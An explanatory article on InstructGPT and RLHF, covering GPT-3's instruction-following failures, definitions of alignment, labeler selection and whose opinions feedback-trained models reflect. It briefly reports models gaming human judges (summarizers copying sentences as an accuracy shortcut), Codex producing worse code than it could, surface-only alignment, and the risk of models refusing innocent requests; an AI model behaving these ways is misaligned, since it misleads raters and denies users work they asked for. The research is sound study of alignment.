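# InstructGPT: training language models with human feedback to follow instructions, and the finding that they were not aligned with their users

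## Why GPT-3 often failed to do what users asked

InstructGPT is a family of language models, which are programs that produce text. OpenAI built it from an earlier model, GPT-3, and described it in early 2022. GPT-3 could respond to a request with fluent writing that had little to do with it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) traced this to the way OpenAI had trained GPT-3. They called models like it "not aligned" with their users, meaning roughly that the models did not act on what the user wanted. After further training on example answers and rankings from paid contractors, the model followed instructions better, was somewhat more truthful and, when asked to be respectful, was less toxic, but it was no less biased. OpenAI used essentially the same method to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

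### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, GPT-3 learned from a collection of documents containing about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A filtered copy of the public web made up some 60 percent of the training mix, and the rest came from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind.

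The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

To get a response out of such a model, the user supplies a prompt x, and the software draws one token after another from the model's probabilities until it has a continuation y. The chance of any particular continuation is

P(y | x) = P(xy) / P(x)

which is the probability of prompt and continuation as one running text, divided by the probability of the prompt alone. Nothing in that ratio stands for a request, or for a person making one. The prompt is simply the top of a page, and the model fills in the rest of the page.

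Suppose the sentence "Write a story about a dragon" appears eleven times in the training text, ten times in lists of classroom exercises and once above a finished story. A model that had learned those frequencies perfectly would respond with another exercise ten times out of eleven, and the measure used in training would not count this as a mistake.

Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it treated the request as "text on a random webpage". InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

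### The frog in ancient Greece

The clearest example Ouyang and colleagues printed is a prompt for a short story, in French, about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments in French. The first is for a story about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their tales. The second involves a young man and a girl in a distant era, and the third a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. GPT-3 didn't write a story, and none of the assignments includes a frog. But the French is good, the themes are close to the original, and the response would look natural in a teacher's handout.

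In InstructGPT's story, a lost and exhausted frog jumps into a time machine and comes out on a sweet-smelling night in an ancient city of sloping streets and little inns. The story is imperfect, because the frog crosses the Roman forum and hops through several more centuries before she reaches Greece.

One pair of samples proves little, and the researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference between the models. But they did not hand-pick the outputs, and they sampled GPT-3 at a setting that suited it better than the one they used for InstructGPT. The contrast was less clear when the same request was made in Swedish. GPT-3 again wrote writing exercises, including one about the reader's regrets and one about a future wife. InstructGPT told the frog's story, but almost entirely in English, with the Swedish word for frog in a couple of places.

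The same thing happened with more everyday requests. Given a definition of "serendipity" and told to use the word in a sentence, GPT-3 wrote three new definitions, all wrong, and repeated the instruction after each one. Given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and told to make a shopping list from it, GPT-3 added the recipe's missing last step, which was to bake the dish until the cheese melts. When asked what a list does in a piece of computer code, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options, like those on an exam.

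GPT-3 did answer the code question in the last example about half the time, so its failure to follow instructions was a tendency that depended on what the prompt looked like. When the researchers gave it a news article followed by three numbered questions, it wrote three numbered answers, one of them mistaken. On the web, numbered questions under a passage very often have answers below them, so continuing the page and doing the task are the same. They are also the same when the user only wants a half-written paragraph continued. Contractors labeled about 15 percent of the prompts in one of the InstructGPT training sets as requests to continue a text.

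### Prompting as a workaround

Because GPT-3 continues documents, people who used it in 2020 and 2021 learned to write the beginning of a document in which the desired answer would come next. This is what "prompting" meant at the time. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), said users could "coax" GPT-3 into performing a task with carefully engineered text.

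Ouyang and colleagues give invented but realistic examples of the prompts people sent to each model. Someone using an early instruction-following model would ask it to summarize a text for a second-grade student and paste in the text. Someone using GPT-3 would write the beginning of a document for the model to continue. In one example, the user writes that their second grader asked what a passage means, includes the passage, and adds a line saying that they rephrased it in plain terms, ending with a colon so that the model supplies the rephrasing. Similarly, a user who wanted names for a baby boy would type a heading, list Alfred and Theo as numbers one and two, and leave number three blank.

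A more systematic version is to show the model finished examples of the task first. Brown and colleagues distinguished three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only a plain-language instruction. The one-shot setting adds one worked example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100. The examples make it much clearer what kind of text is underway, but they don't change the model's parameters. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with many. Brown and colleagues thought the bare instruction was sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-meter dash might be unsure what to put in it.

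Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The developer takes a pretrained model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Before GPT-3, this generally meant collecting thousands or hundreds of thousands of labeled examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid that, so they used prompting instead. InstructGPT was also fine-tuned, but its training examples covered whatever people happened to ask for rather than a single task.

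To compare InstructGPT fairly with a well-prompted GPT-3, two of the InstructGPT researchers held a small contest. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for an opening text that would get it to follow instructions, and each entered two candidates. The winning text improved GPT-3's answers considerably, but the contractors who judged the outputs still preferred InstructGPT's. Most users would also put less time and expertise into a prompt than these researchers did.

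Prompting worked some of the time, and since a prompt can't draw out an ability a model lacks, GPT-3 must already have been able to do some of what users asked. It could write stories, for example, but didn't reliably write one when simply asked to. OpenAI suggested that its new training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users had trouble eliciting, and pointed out that this training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in pretraining.

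### A misaligned objective

Ouyang and colleagues blame the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up. They call the language modeling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Elsewhere they call next-word prediction "only a proxy" for what people want from these models. "Misaligned" here describes a mismatch between two goals that people might set for a model, and doesn't imply that the model has plans of its own.

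OpenAI said the same reasoning also explains, "in part", why GPT-3 produced untruthful and toxic text. Web pages contain plenty of errors and abuse, and a model that predicts web pages well will reproduce some of both.

Before 2022, Brown and colleagues had already listed the pretraining objective among GPT-3's more fundamental limitations. They wrote that it weights every token equally, regardless of which ones are important to get right. It also requires users to frame every task as a prediction problem, although something like a virtual assistant might be better thought of as taking actions toward a goal. They expected that scaling up prediction would eventually run into limits, and proposed learning the objective from humans as one remedy.

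Making the model bigger does not solve this problem by itself, because more parameters only make a model better at what it is trained to do, which is predict text. If exercises are what usually comes after text like the frog prompt, a small model might write a clumsy list of them and a large model a list good enough for a teacher to use, but even a perfect predictor would still write exercises. Size does help when the prompt makes the task clear. Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of worked examples often grew with the size of the model, so larger models were better at inferring the task from the prompt, though the user still had to supply the examples.

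Larger GPT-3 models were better at predicting text but not consistently better at answering truthfully. Ouyang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and reported the results in the appendix to the InstructGPT study. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, accuracy without examples rose with size from 55 to 67 to 78 percent. That task is close to what pretraining rewards. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative stayed between 19 and 27 percent for all three sizes and all three styles of prompt, with no steady rise. Other models graded these answers, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. In the study's best-known comparison, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to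 those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

According to the study, bigger models are not "inherently" better at following instructions. That seems right, though it leaves open the possibility that scale could help. How often a pretrained model carries out a bare request depends on how often its training text contains requests followed by responses, and adding parameters does not change that text.

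### From simulated robots to written instructions

OpenAI's remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce output that scores well on a second model, which is trained on human judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and choose the one that showed better behavior. From about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which had no obvious scoring formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). With 5,000 human comparisons, they could make its prose more cheerful or more vividly descriptive. For summarization, 60,000 comparisons produced what they called "smart copiers", models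 that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some of the judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summarization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using Reddit posts. They settled on a repeated cycle of collecting comparisons, training a model to predict them, and optimizing against its predictions. InstructGPT applied the same procedure to nearly anything a customer might type.

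OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 through its API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive text back. In January 2021, a year before it announced InstructGPT, it added a beta version of its first instruction-following model to the API. That model had been trained only to imitate answers written by contractors, and the prompts customers sent to it were used to train its successors. On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT and made it the default on the API. It said the deployed versions were trained with a slightly different method from the one in the study. Axios reported that the paper was posted on OpenAI's site the same day. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* appeared as a preprint on March 4, 2022, and later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

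## What the paper meant by a model aligned with its users

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 was not aligned with its users. They considered a model aligned if it acted in accordance with the user's intention, and more specifically if its answers were helpful, honest and harmless. They took both the general definition and the three criteria from earlier work, and conceded that the meaning of alignment had long been "vague and confusing".

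### Stated and unstated intentions

The first part of the definition comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which asked how to create agents that behave as their user intends. Jan Leike was then at the AI company DeepMind and later co-led the team behind InstructGPT. He and his coauthors thought this was difficult because people often know what they want from a task but can't write it down as a score. They proposed training the agent on feedback from its user. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT on human feedback too, but it came from labelers, the contractors who wrote and ranked answers.

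Leike and colleagues limited the alignment problem to one agent and one user. They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and when an agent should disobey. InstructGPT served many customers, so its developers could not avoid these questions.

Ouyang and colleagues distinguished a user's explicit intention, that the model follow the instruction, from implicit ones, such as that the answer be truthful and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. Someone who asks for a summary of a news article doesn't usually ask for it to be free of invented quotes, but would be annoyed to find some. Labelers had to infer both kinds of intention from the prompt. Their guidelines were to favor answers to the question a user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and not to assume that "football" meant American football.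 They skipped prompts when they couldn't tell what the task was.

The idea of an implicit intention works well for truthfulness, which most users want, but less well for preventing harm to other people. A user who asks for a cruel joke about a coworker intends the cruelty, and it would be odd to say they implicitly want the model to be kind. The "implicit intention" here is a limit that the researchers, or society, would place on what the user can have.

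### Turning three criteria into measurements

The second layer comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021). They worked at Anthropic, though Askell had also contributed to InstructGPT while at OpenAI. They chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" because the words are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI, but they warned that all three are ambiguous. By their definition, a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests. Ouyang and colleagues required only that a helpful model help users solve their task, whether or not the task is good for them.

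The InstructGPT paper compared the helpfulness of models mainly by labeler preference. Labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt. They also rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7, and noted whether it attempted the right task and kept to constraints such as a length limit.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler who sees only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. About 8 percent of the test prompts were labeled "intent unclear". A ranking also doesn't record what happens after the user receives a response. A labeler can see that a cover letter reads well, but not whether the applicant had to rewrite it or got an interview. Rankings are also relative, so the best of four poor answers still ranks first.

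Honesty was harder to measure because it depends on whether a speaker believes what they say. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not infer a model's beliefs, since the model is "a big black box". They instead measured truthfulness, which is whether the model's statements about the world are true. Labelers recorded how often a model made up information in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should draw only on the supplied text. The researchers also used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They said the two tests capture only a small part of truthfulness.

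A test of truthfulness can misjudge a model's honesty. A model that repeats a wrong date because its training text had the date wrong fails the test without being dishonest. A model whose internal calculations favored a different answer passes if it gives the true one, even if it does so dishonestly, only because raters tend to like that answer. Askell and colleagues had also included calibration under honesty, so that a model expressing 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time. They also wanted models to be accurate about their own abilities and not to imply, for example, that they could book a flight when they couldn't. Neither of the InstructGPT tests measures calibration or whether a model describes its abilities accurately.

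The labelers' guidelines were broader than these tests. For instance, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model was supposed to reject the premise, because answering that the reasons are "not totally clear" would be misleading. But the guidelines also used "truthful" where Askell and colleagues had used "honest". In the NeurIPS version of the study, Ouyang and colleagues made the same change to the definition itself, calling models aligned if they are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but still credited the definition to the Anthropic researchers.

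The researchers first measured harm by asking labelers whether each answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Toxic writing from a chatbot could hurt the person reading it, for example, but could also help a developer build a filter for such writing. The prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the models, so labelers often had no finished product to consider.

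Labelers answered yes-or-no questions about whether each output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice, encouraged or failed to discourage violence or self-harm, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. The researchers also used public benchmarks for toxicity and bias.

Labelers can answer most of these questions from the text alone, but the questions miss harm that doesn't show in the wording. A polite phishing email contains no slurs, sex or violence. The questions also flag text that harms nobody, such as a murder in a detective story. One of the study's sample prompts sets up a chatbot named Marv that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. This user wants a rude reply, but a labeler might still mark it as inappropriate for a customer assistant. Several of the traits were so rare in both models' answers that OpenAI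 found no significant difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3 on them.

Bai, Jones and colleagues used the same three criteria in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and called their definition pragmatic. They worried that their training might align models only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies that could still appear in subtler situations. The three criteria can't rule this out because they describe only visible traits.

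### Different priorities in training and evaluation

The three criteria sometimes conflict. When labelers produced the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, Ouyang and colleagues explained, "this is what we really care about".

Training for those priorities would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which the researchers left for later. Some applications are riskier than others, so they thought developers would probably need to be able to adjust what a model refuses. They were also concerned that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests.

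The evaluation guidelines told labelers to rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one in most cases. The more helpful answer was to rank higher only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications. If two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

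One of the study's sample prompts asks for key points to know when studying ancient Greece. One answer might explain the city-states, Athenian democracy, the wars with Persia and the conquests of Alexander, but date the battle of Marathon to 491 BC, a year too early. A second might say only that Greece consisted of city-states and that Athens was a democracy. The general rule would rank the second answer higher because everything in it is true. But the first answer is far more useful, its mistake is small and the stakes are low, so the exception applies and the first answer ranks higher.

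Now suppose a parent asks how to give a child fever medicine. One answer covers everything the parent needs to know but gets the time between doses slightly wrong. The other just says to follow the directions on the label. Because this is medical advice, the exception doesn't apply, and the short answer ranks first. Under the priorities used for the training data, the longer answer could well have ranked first both times.

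Labelers therefore judged InstructGPT by a different standard from the one behind its training data. Where the criteria conflicted, this probably worked against InstructGPT, since its training favored the more helpful answer, so its lead over GPT-3 is unlikely to come only from having learned the rules used to grade it. For many prompts the order of priorities would hardly matter. A request for ten science fiction books, for example, rarely creates a conflict between what the user wants and anyone's safety, and labelers marked only about 7 percent of the prompts in one training set as containing sensitive content. Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness may have been more common, because a longer answer has more room for mistakes. Measuring how often the change affected the result would require ranking the same answers under both sets of priorities.

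The paper used labeler preference as a proxy for helpfulness, but in the final evaluations it didn't reflect helpfulness alone. Labelers could prefer an answer because it was more useful or because the other answer made something up.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. The models learned this from training data in which labelers had put the user's request first. The limitation results from what the researchers chose to reward, so it is not evidence that the training method failed.

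The two sets of priorities roughly match the two layers of the definition. Putting the user's request first fits acting on the user's intention, while putting truthfulness and harmlessness first also protects other people. Askell and colleagues had distinguished conflicts within one person's interests, as when an honest answer hurts the listener's feelings, from conflicts between people, as when someone asks for help building a bomb. They thought a single AI very likely could not be maximally aligned with any two different people. When the user's interests conflicted with other people's, labelers generally put the user first in producing InstructGPT's training data but often put other people first in the evaluation.

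### Other things a model could align with

Ouyang and colleagues said that, for simplicity, they aligned InstructGPT to "the inferred user intention". For the alternatives, they cited Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which distinguished six possible targets. Another of the study's sample prompts, a request for a creative Facebook ad aimed at parents, shows how these targets differ. Suppose the product is an herbal syrup meant to help toddlers sleep.

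| Target | The model does | Result for the syrup ad |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | A creative ad aimed at parents, possibly citing a clinical trial that never happened |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means | An ad that the seller could actually run, without invented facts |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behavior shows they prefer | An ad like the seller's earlier ones, even if those played on parents' fears |
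| Informed (or ideal) preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | An ad that allows for facts the seller may not know, such as the rules on health claims |
| Interests | what is objectively best for the user | Perhaps advice to have the syrup tested before advertising it |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | An ad that informs parents honestly, or no ad if the syrup is dangerous |

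Gabriel found problems with each of these. Following instructions literally gives people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Following intentions is better, but people can intend foolish or cruel things. Behavior is hard to interpret because many goals could explain the same choices. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may settle for less than they deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment.

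Better information would remove some mistakes, but a perfectly informed seller might still want to frighten parents. A person's interests are a better guide in some ways, but stealing can also be in someone's interest. The remaining option is values, which raises the problem of whose values to use. Gabriel proposed looking for fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that researchers have mostly tried to align AI with a single operator. In the syrup example, that operator is the seller, although toddlers are most at risk.

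If GPT-3 responded to this prompt with three more advertising briefs, it would be misaligned with both the seller's instructions and the seller's intentions. The study has fairly direct evidence on both, because labelers checked whether answers attempted the right task. But GPT-3 often did what users intended when they wrote the beginning of a document and wanted the rest, so "not aligned with their users" describes its response to plain requests better than it describes every use.

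The claim is plausible for revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests, but the study didn't test it for any of them. Labelers gave their opinions of answers to other people's prompts. Those opinions can't show what the users themselves chose, what they would have wanted with better information, or whether the answers did them any good.

When alignment is judged by values, InstructGPT can do worse than GPT-3 on a particular prompt. If the syrup is dangerous, GPT-3's three useless advertising briefs do less harm than a persuasive ad from InstructGPT. That doesn't make GPT-3 aligned with anyone's values, since it would respond just as uselessly to a request for an ad for bicycle helmets.

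### Misaligned or just incapable

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues studied Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on computer code. They informally called a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it. They counted failures caused by a lack of ability as incompetence, not misalignment.

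They put both words in quotation marks, and noted that it is unclear how far a language model can have intentions at all. So they also gave a test that researchers can apply from the outside. Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

- it is capable of outputting A;
- it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

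A model counts as capable of a task even if it doesn't normally show the ability, as long as someone could get it to do the task with a better prompt or by fine-tuning it on much less data than pretraining used.

Chen and colleagues tried this on Codex by giving it prompts that contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one step too many. Codex wrote buggier code after these prompts than after clean ones, so it was capable of better code than it produced. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with model size, which suggests that this kind of failure could get worse as models become more capable.

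The evidence for the second condition was weaker, because the researchers only assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to recognize the instruction. They also thought it unlikely that the bugs had merely confused the model by being unlike its training data, since public code is full of such mistakes.

By this test, GPT-3's failure to follow instructions is a good example of misalignment. GPT-3 was clearly able to answer the question about what a list does in a piece of code, because it did so about half the time. For the French story about the frog, the evidence of ability comes from InstructGPT, which wrote the story after comparatively little further training. InstructGPT also responds differently to someone who wants a story and someone who wants a list of ideas, which suggests that GPT-3 could have learned to tell these requests apart with similarly little training.

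The case is less clear for false statements. OpenAI listed untruthful output among the signs that GPT-3 was not aligned with its users, but a count of false answers doesn't separate misalignment from ignorance. If GPT-3 repeated a popular myth but would have answered a differently worded prompt correctly, the error counts as misalignment under the test. If it had never learned the fact, neither a better prompt nor a little fine-tuning would have produced the right answer, and the error was due to ignorance.

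Researchers show that a model had a hidden ability by bringing it out, so the success of InstructGPT's training is a large part of the reason for calling GPT-3 misaligned by this test. But it is hard to distinguish bringing out an old ability from teaching a new one. Chen and colleagues said only that the fine-tuning data should be "much smaller" than the pretraining data, and admitted in a footnote that their definition had various problems.

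## Whose prompts and judgments trained the model

OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and about 40 labelers wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The labelers also wrote the first prompts, because OpenAI needed instructions to train on and GPT-3's users rarely sent any.

### From invented tasks to customers' requests

The labelers wrote three kinds of prompts. For plain prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For few-shot prompts, they added worked examples to an instruction, such as tweets already marked positive or negative. For user-based prompts, they worked from the uses people described when applying for access to OpenAI's API. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate labeler first reduced the applications to vague descriptions of tasks.

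OpenAI trained its 2021 beta model on these prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then collected the prompts that customers tried on that model in the Playground. Whenever customers switched to the model, they saw an alert that OpenAI could use their prompts for training. The researchers didn't use prompts from customers' finished products, because informed consent was harder to get for those prompts.

The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept no more than about 200 from any one customer, and filtered personal information out of the training data. They also split the data by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, if a company had repeatedly sent the same template with different text pasted in, nearly identical prompts could have ended up in both sets.

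The prompts went into three training sets. Labelers wrote answers to the first set and ranked models' answers to the second. The third, used for reinforcement learning, had no human answers or rankings.

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

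Labelers wrote 89 percent of the demonstration prompts, so the model first learned to follow instructions mostly from tasks invented by paid contractors. The total overstates the variety of these tasks, since the researchers made several training prompts from one few-shot instruction by choosing different sets of examples. The median answer was 18 tokens long for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Customers had much more influence on the later stages. The reinforcement learning set contained about six prompts per customer, which works out to roughly 5,200 customers.

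Labelers sorted the customers' prompts in the ranking data by use. The largest share, 45.6 percent, asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an email. Open-ended questions made up 12.4 percent, brainstorming 11.2, chat 8.4, rewriting 6.6, summarizing 4.2, classification 3.5, questions about a supplied text 2.6 and extracting information 1.9. Other uses made up 3.5 percent.

A language detector classified about 96 percent of the data as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99 percent or more. About 1 percent of the ranking prompts asked for a moral judgment, and about 8 percent asked for opinionated content. Contested values were therefore a small part of the labelers' explicit work, although nearly every ranking required choices about tone, length and caution.

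### How OpenAI chose the labelers

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The researchers selected them by four criteria:

- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers about which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings;
- how often a candidate agreed with the researchers' rankings of several answers to the same prompt;
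- how well a candidate answered a few sensitive prompts, as rated by the researchers from 1 to 7;
- which topics or cultural groups a candidate felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

OpenAI couldn't legally hire people based on demographics, so it used the last question to look for a team with broad knowledge. The researchers aimed for 75 percent agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively.

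Ouyang and colleagues used their own judgments as the standard for the first three criteria, so the selection favored candidates who already thought as they did. After hiring the labelers, they trained them, gave them detailed instructions that changed during the project, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small so that they could communicate this closely. This probably made the data more consistent, but it also means that the 40 labelers' opinions were not fully independent.

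Only 19 labelers, about half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves, so each respondent counts for about five percentage points. Of those who answered, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and the rest came from seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and 89 percent had a college degree. Half were men and 44 percent women. More than half chose "Southeast Asian" as their ethnicity, possibly including some of the Bangladeshis, since the published categories did not include South Asian. The survey is reasonable evidence that the team was young and educated, but too many labelers didn't reply for it to establish the team's makeup.

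### What 72.6 percent agreement means

When two training labelers compared the same answers, they agreed 72.6 percent of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues called this "quite high" for such a complex task. In OpenAI's earlier work on summarization, a much narrower task, researchers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

If ties are left aside, two people who choose between two answers by flipping coins will agree half the time. The labelers did much better than that, but the same figure could describe two very different situations. Suppose first that every comparison has a more popular answer and that each labeler picks it with the same probability p. Two labelers agree when both pick it or both miss it, so

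p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

which gives a p of about 0.84. In this case the labelers share a preference and depart from it about one time in six, and collecting more votes would cancel out most of the noise. Now suppose instead that all labelers agree on 45 percent of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 55 percent. They would again agree about 72.6 percent of the time (45 plus half of 55), but for most comparisons there would be no shared preference to learn.

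The truth is probably somewhere in between. Finding out would require many labelers to judge the same comparisons, but OpenAI usually had only one labeler judge each to save money. With one judgment per comparison, the training data can't distinguish a preference that all labelers would share from one that would split them evenly. The researchers acknowledged that repeated labeling could have shown where a single model was unlikely to suit everyone.

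OpenAI later hired a second group of labelers to test the models. They had contributed no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, so screening was evidently not necessary for high agreement, though the two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty.

Labelers can also agree with each other without agreeing with users. Two labelers who misread a prompt in the same way still agree with each other, and shared instructions can raise agreement whether or not the customers would have endorsed those instructions.

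### Four answers to "who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues named three groups that shaped their model. The model learned directly from the labelers' demonstrations and rankings. The researchers, and through them OpenAI, influenced it by writing the labelers' instructions, which put helpfulness first in the training data, and by settling difficult cases. Customers influenced it through their prompts, which determined the tasks it practiced. Ouyang and colleagues added that these customers were a narrow group. For most of the project, people got access to the API from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the employees' networks. In its announcement, OpenAI also mentioned its API policies as an influence.

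The model learned what users wanted only through the labelers' guesses. In one of the study's sample prompts, the user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for "my career". That user could be a nurse worn out by night shifts, a bored accountant, or a programmer who is testing a career-advice app and has no interest in the ideas. A labeler sees the same sentence in each case and can at best choose an answer that would suit a typical reader.

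Even a labeler who guessed exactly what the customer wanted might not serve the person using the customer's product. In another sample prompt, a friendly AI assistant is talking to someone who wants to cancel a subscription. The subscriber wants to do this quickly, but the company may prefer an assistant that offers a discount and asks for reasons. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, when those people may not want to. Labelers saw only the prompt, so they had little chance of noticing such conflicts.

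The researchers did not claim that they, the labelers or the customers were the right source of preferences. They thought no training process could satisfy everyone at once, and that following the average labeler could be wrong when a text mostly affects a minority group, whose members' views might deserve more weight. They suggested a model that developers could adapt to different groups, though someone would still have to decide which groups to represent. OpenAI also acknowledged that training on English instructions had biased InstructGPT toward the cultural values of English speakers.

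### Whose views later models reflected

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and measured each model's answers by the probability that the model gave to each option.

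Their score takes into account how far apart the answers are. For a question with N ordered answers, it is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the smallest total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The final score is the average over all questions. Suppose a question has four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people split evenly between the first two. A model that always picks the first must move half its probability by one step, so W is 0.5 and the score is about 0.83. A score of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

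By this measure, models trained on human feedback matched the public less well than models with only pretraining. For very conservative Americans, the score fell from 0.772 with the original GPT-3 to 0.661 with text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI trained with human feedback. For liberals, it fell from 0.774 to 0.721. The newer model matched liberals better than very conservative Americans, but it matched both groups less well than GPT-3 did. One reason is that it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, while people within real groups disagree. For example, its answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, a rate found in hardly any group of Democrats.

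The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models most closely matched the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off people. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this fits the labelers' reported demographics, but warned that OpenAI may have used other data and workers for its production models. The link to the labelers is also uncertain because the labeler survey did not ask about politics or income, and few of its respondents were American. The pretrained models also represented Americans over 65 poorly, so the absence of older labelers can't fully explain the poor match with that group. AI21's feedback-trained model showed little of the shift seen in OpenAI's.

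In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had the same people write the prompts and rate the answers, so the labelers were also the users. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening message on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest.

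The ranking of models depended on who was asked. One model rose seven places when the researchers counted only participants from Africa, and another fell seven places among those from Asia. To see how this could affect users, Kirk and colleagues let small random groups from their American and British samples choose a model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated lower. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that did well on average but left non-white participants worse off than the models chosen by mixed groups. In the American sample, participants preferred even the best model only 45 percent of the time when it appeared with three others.

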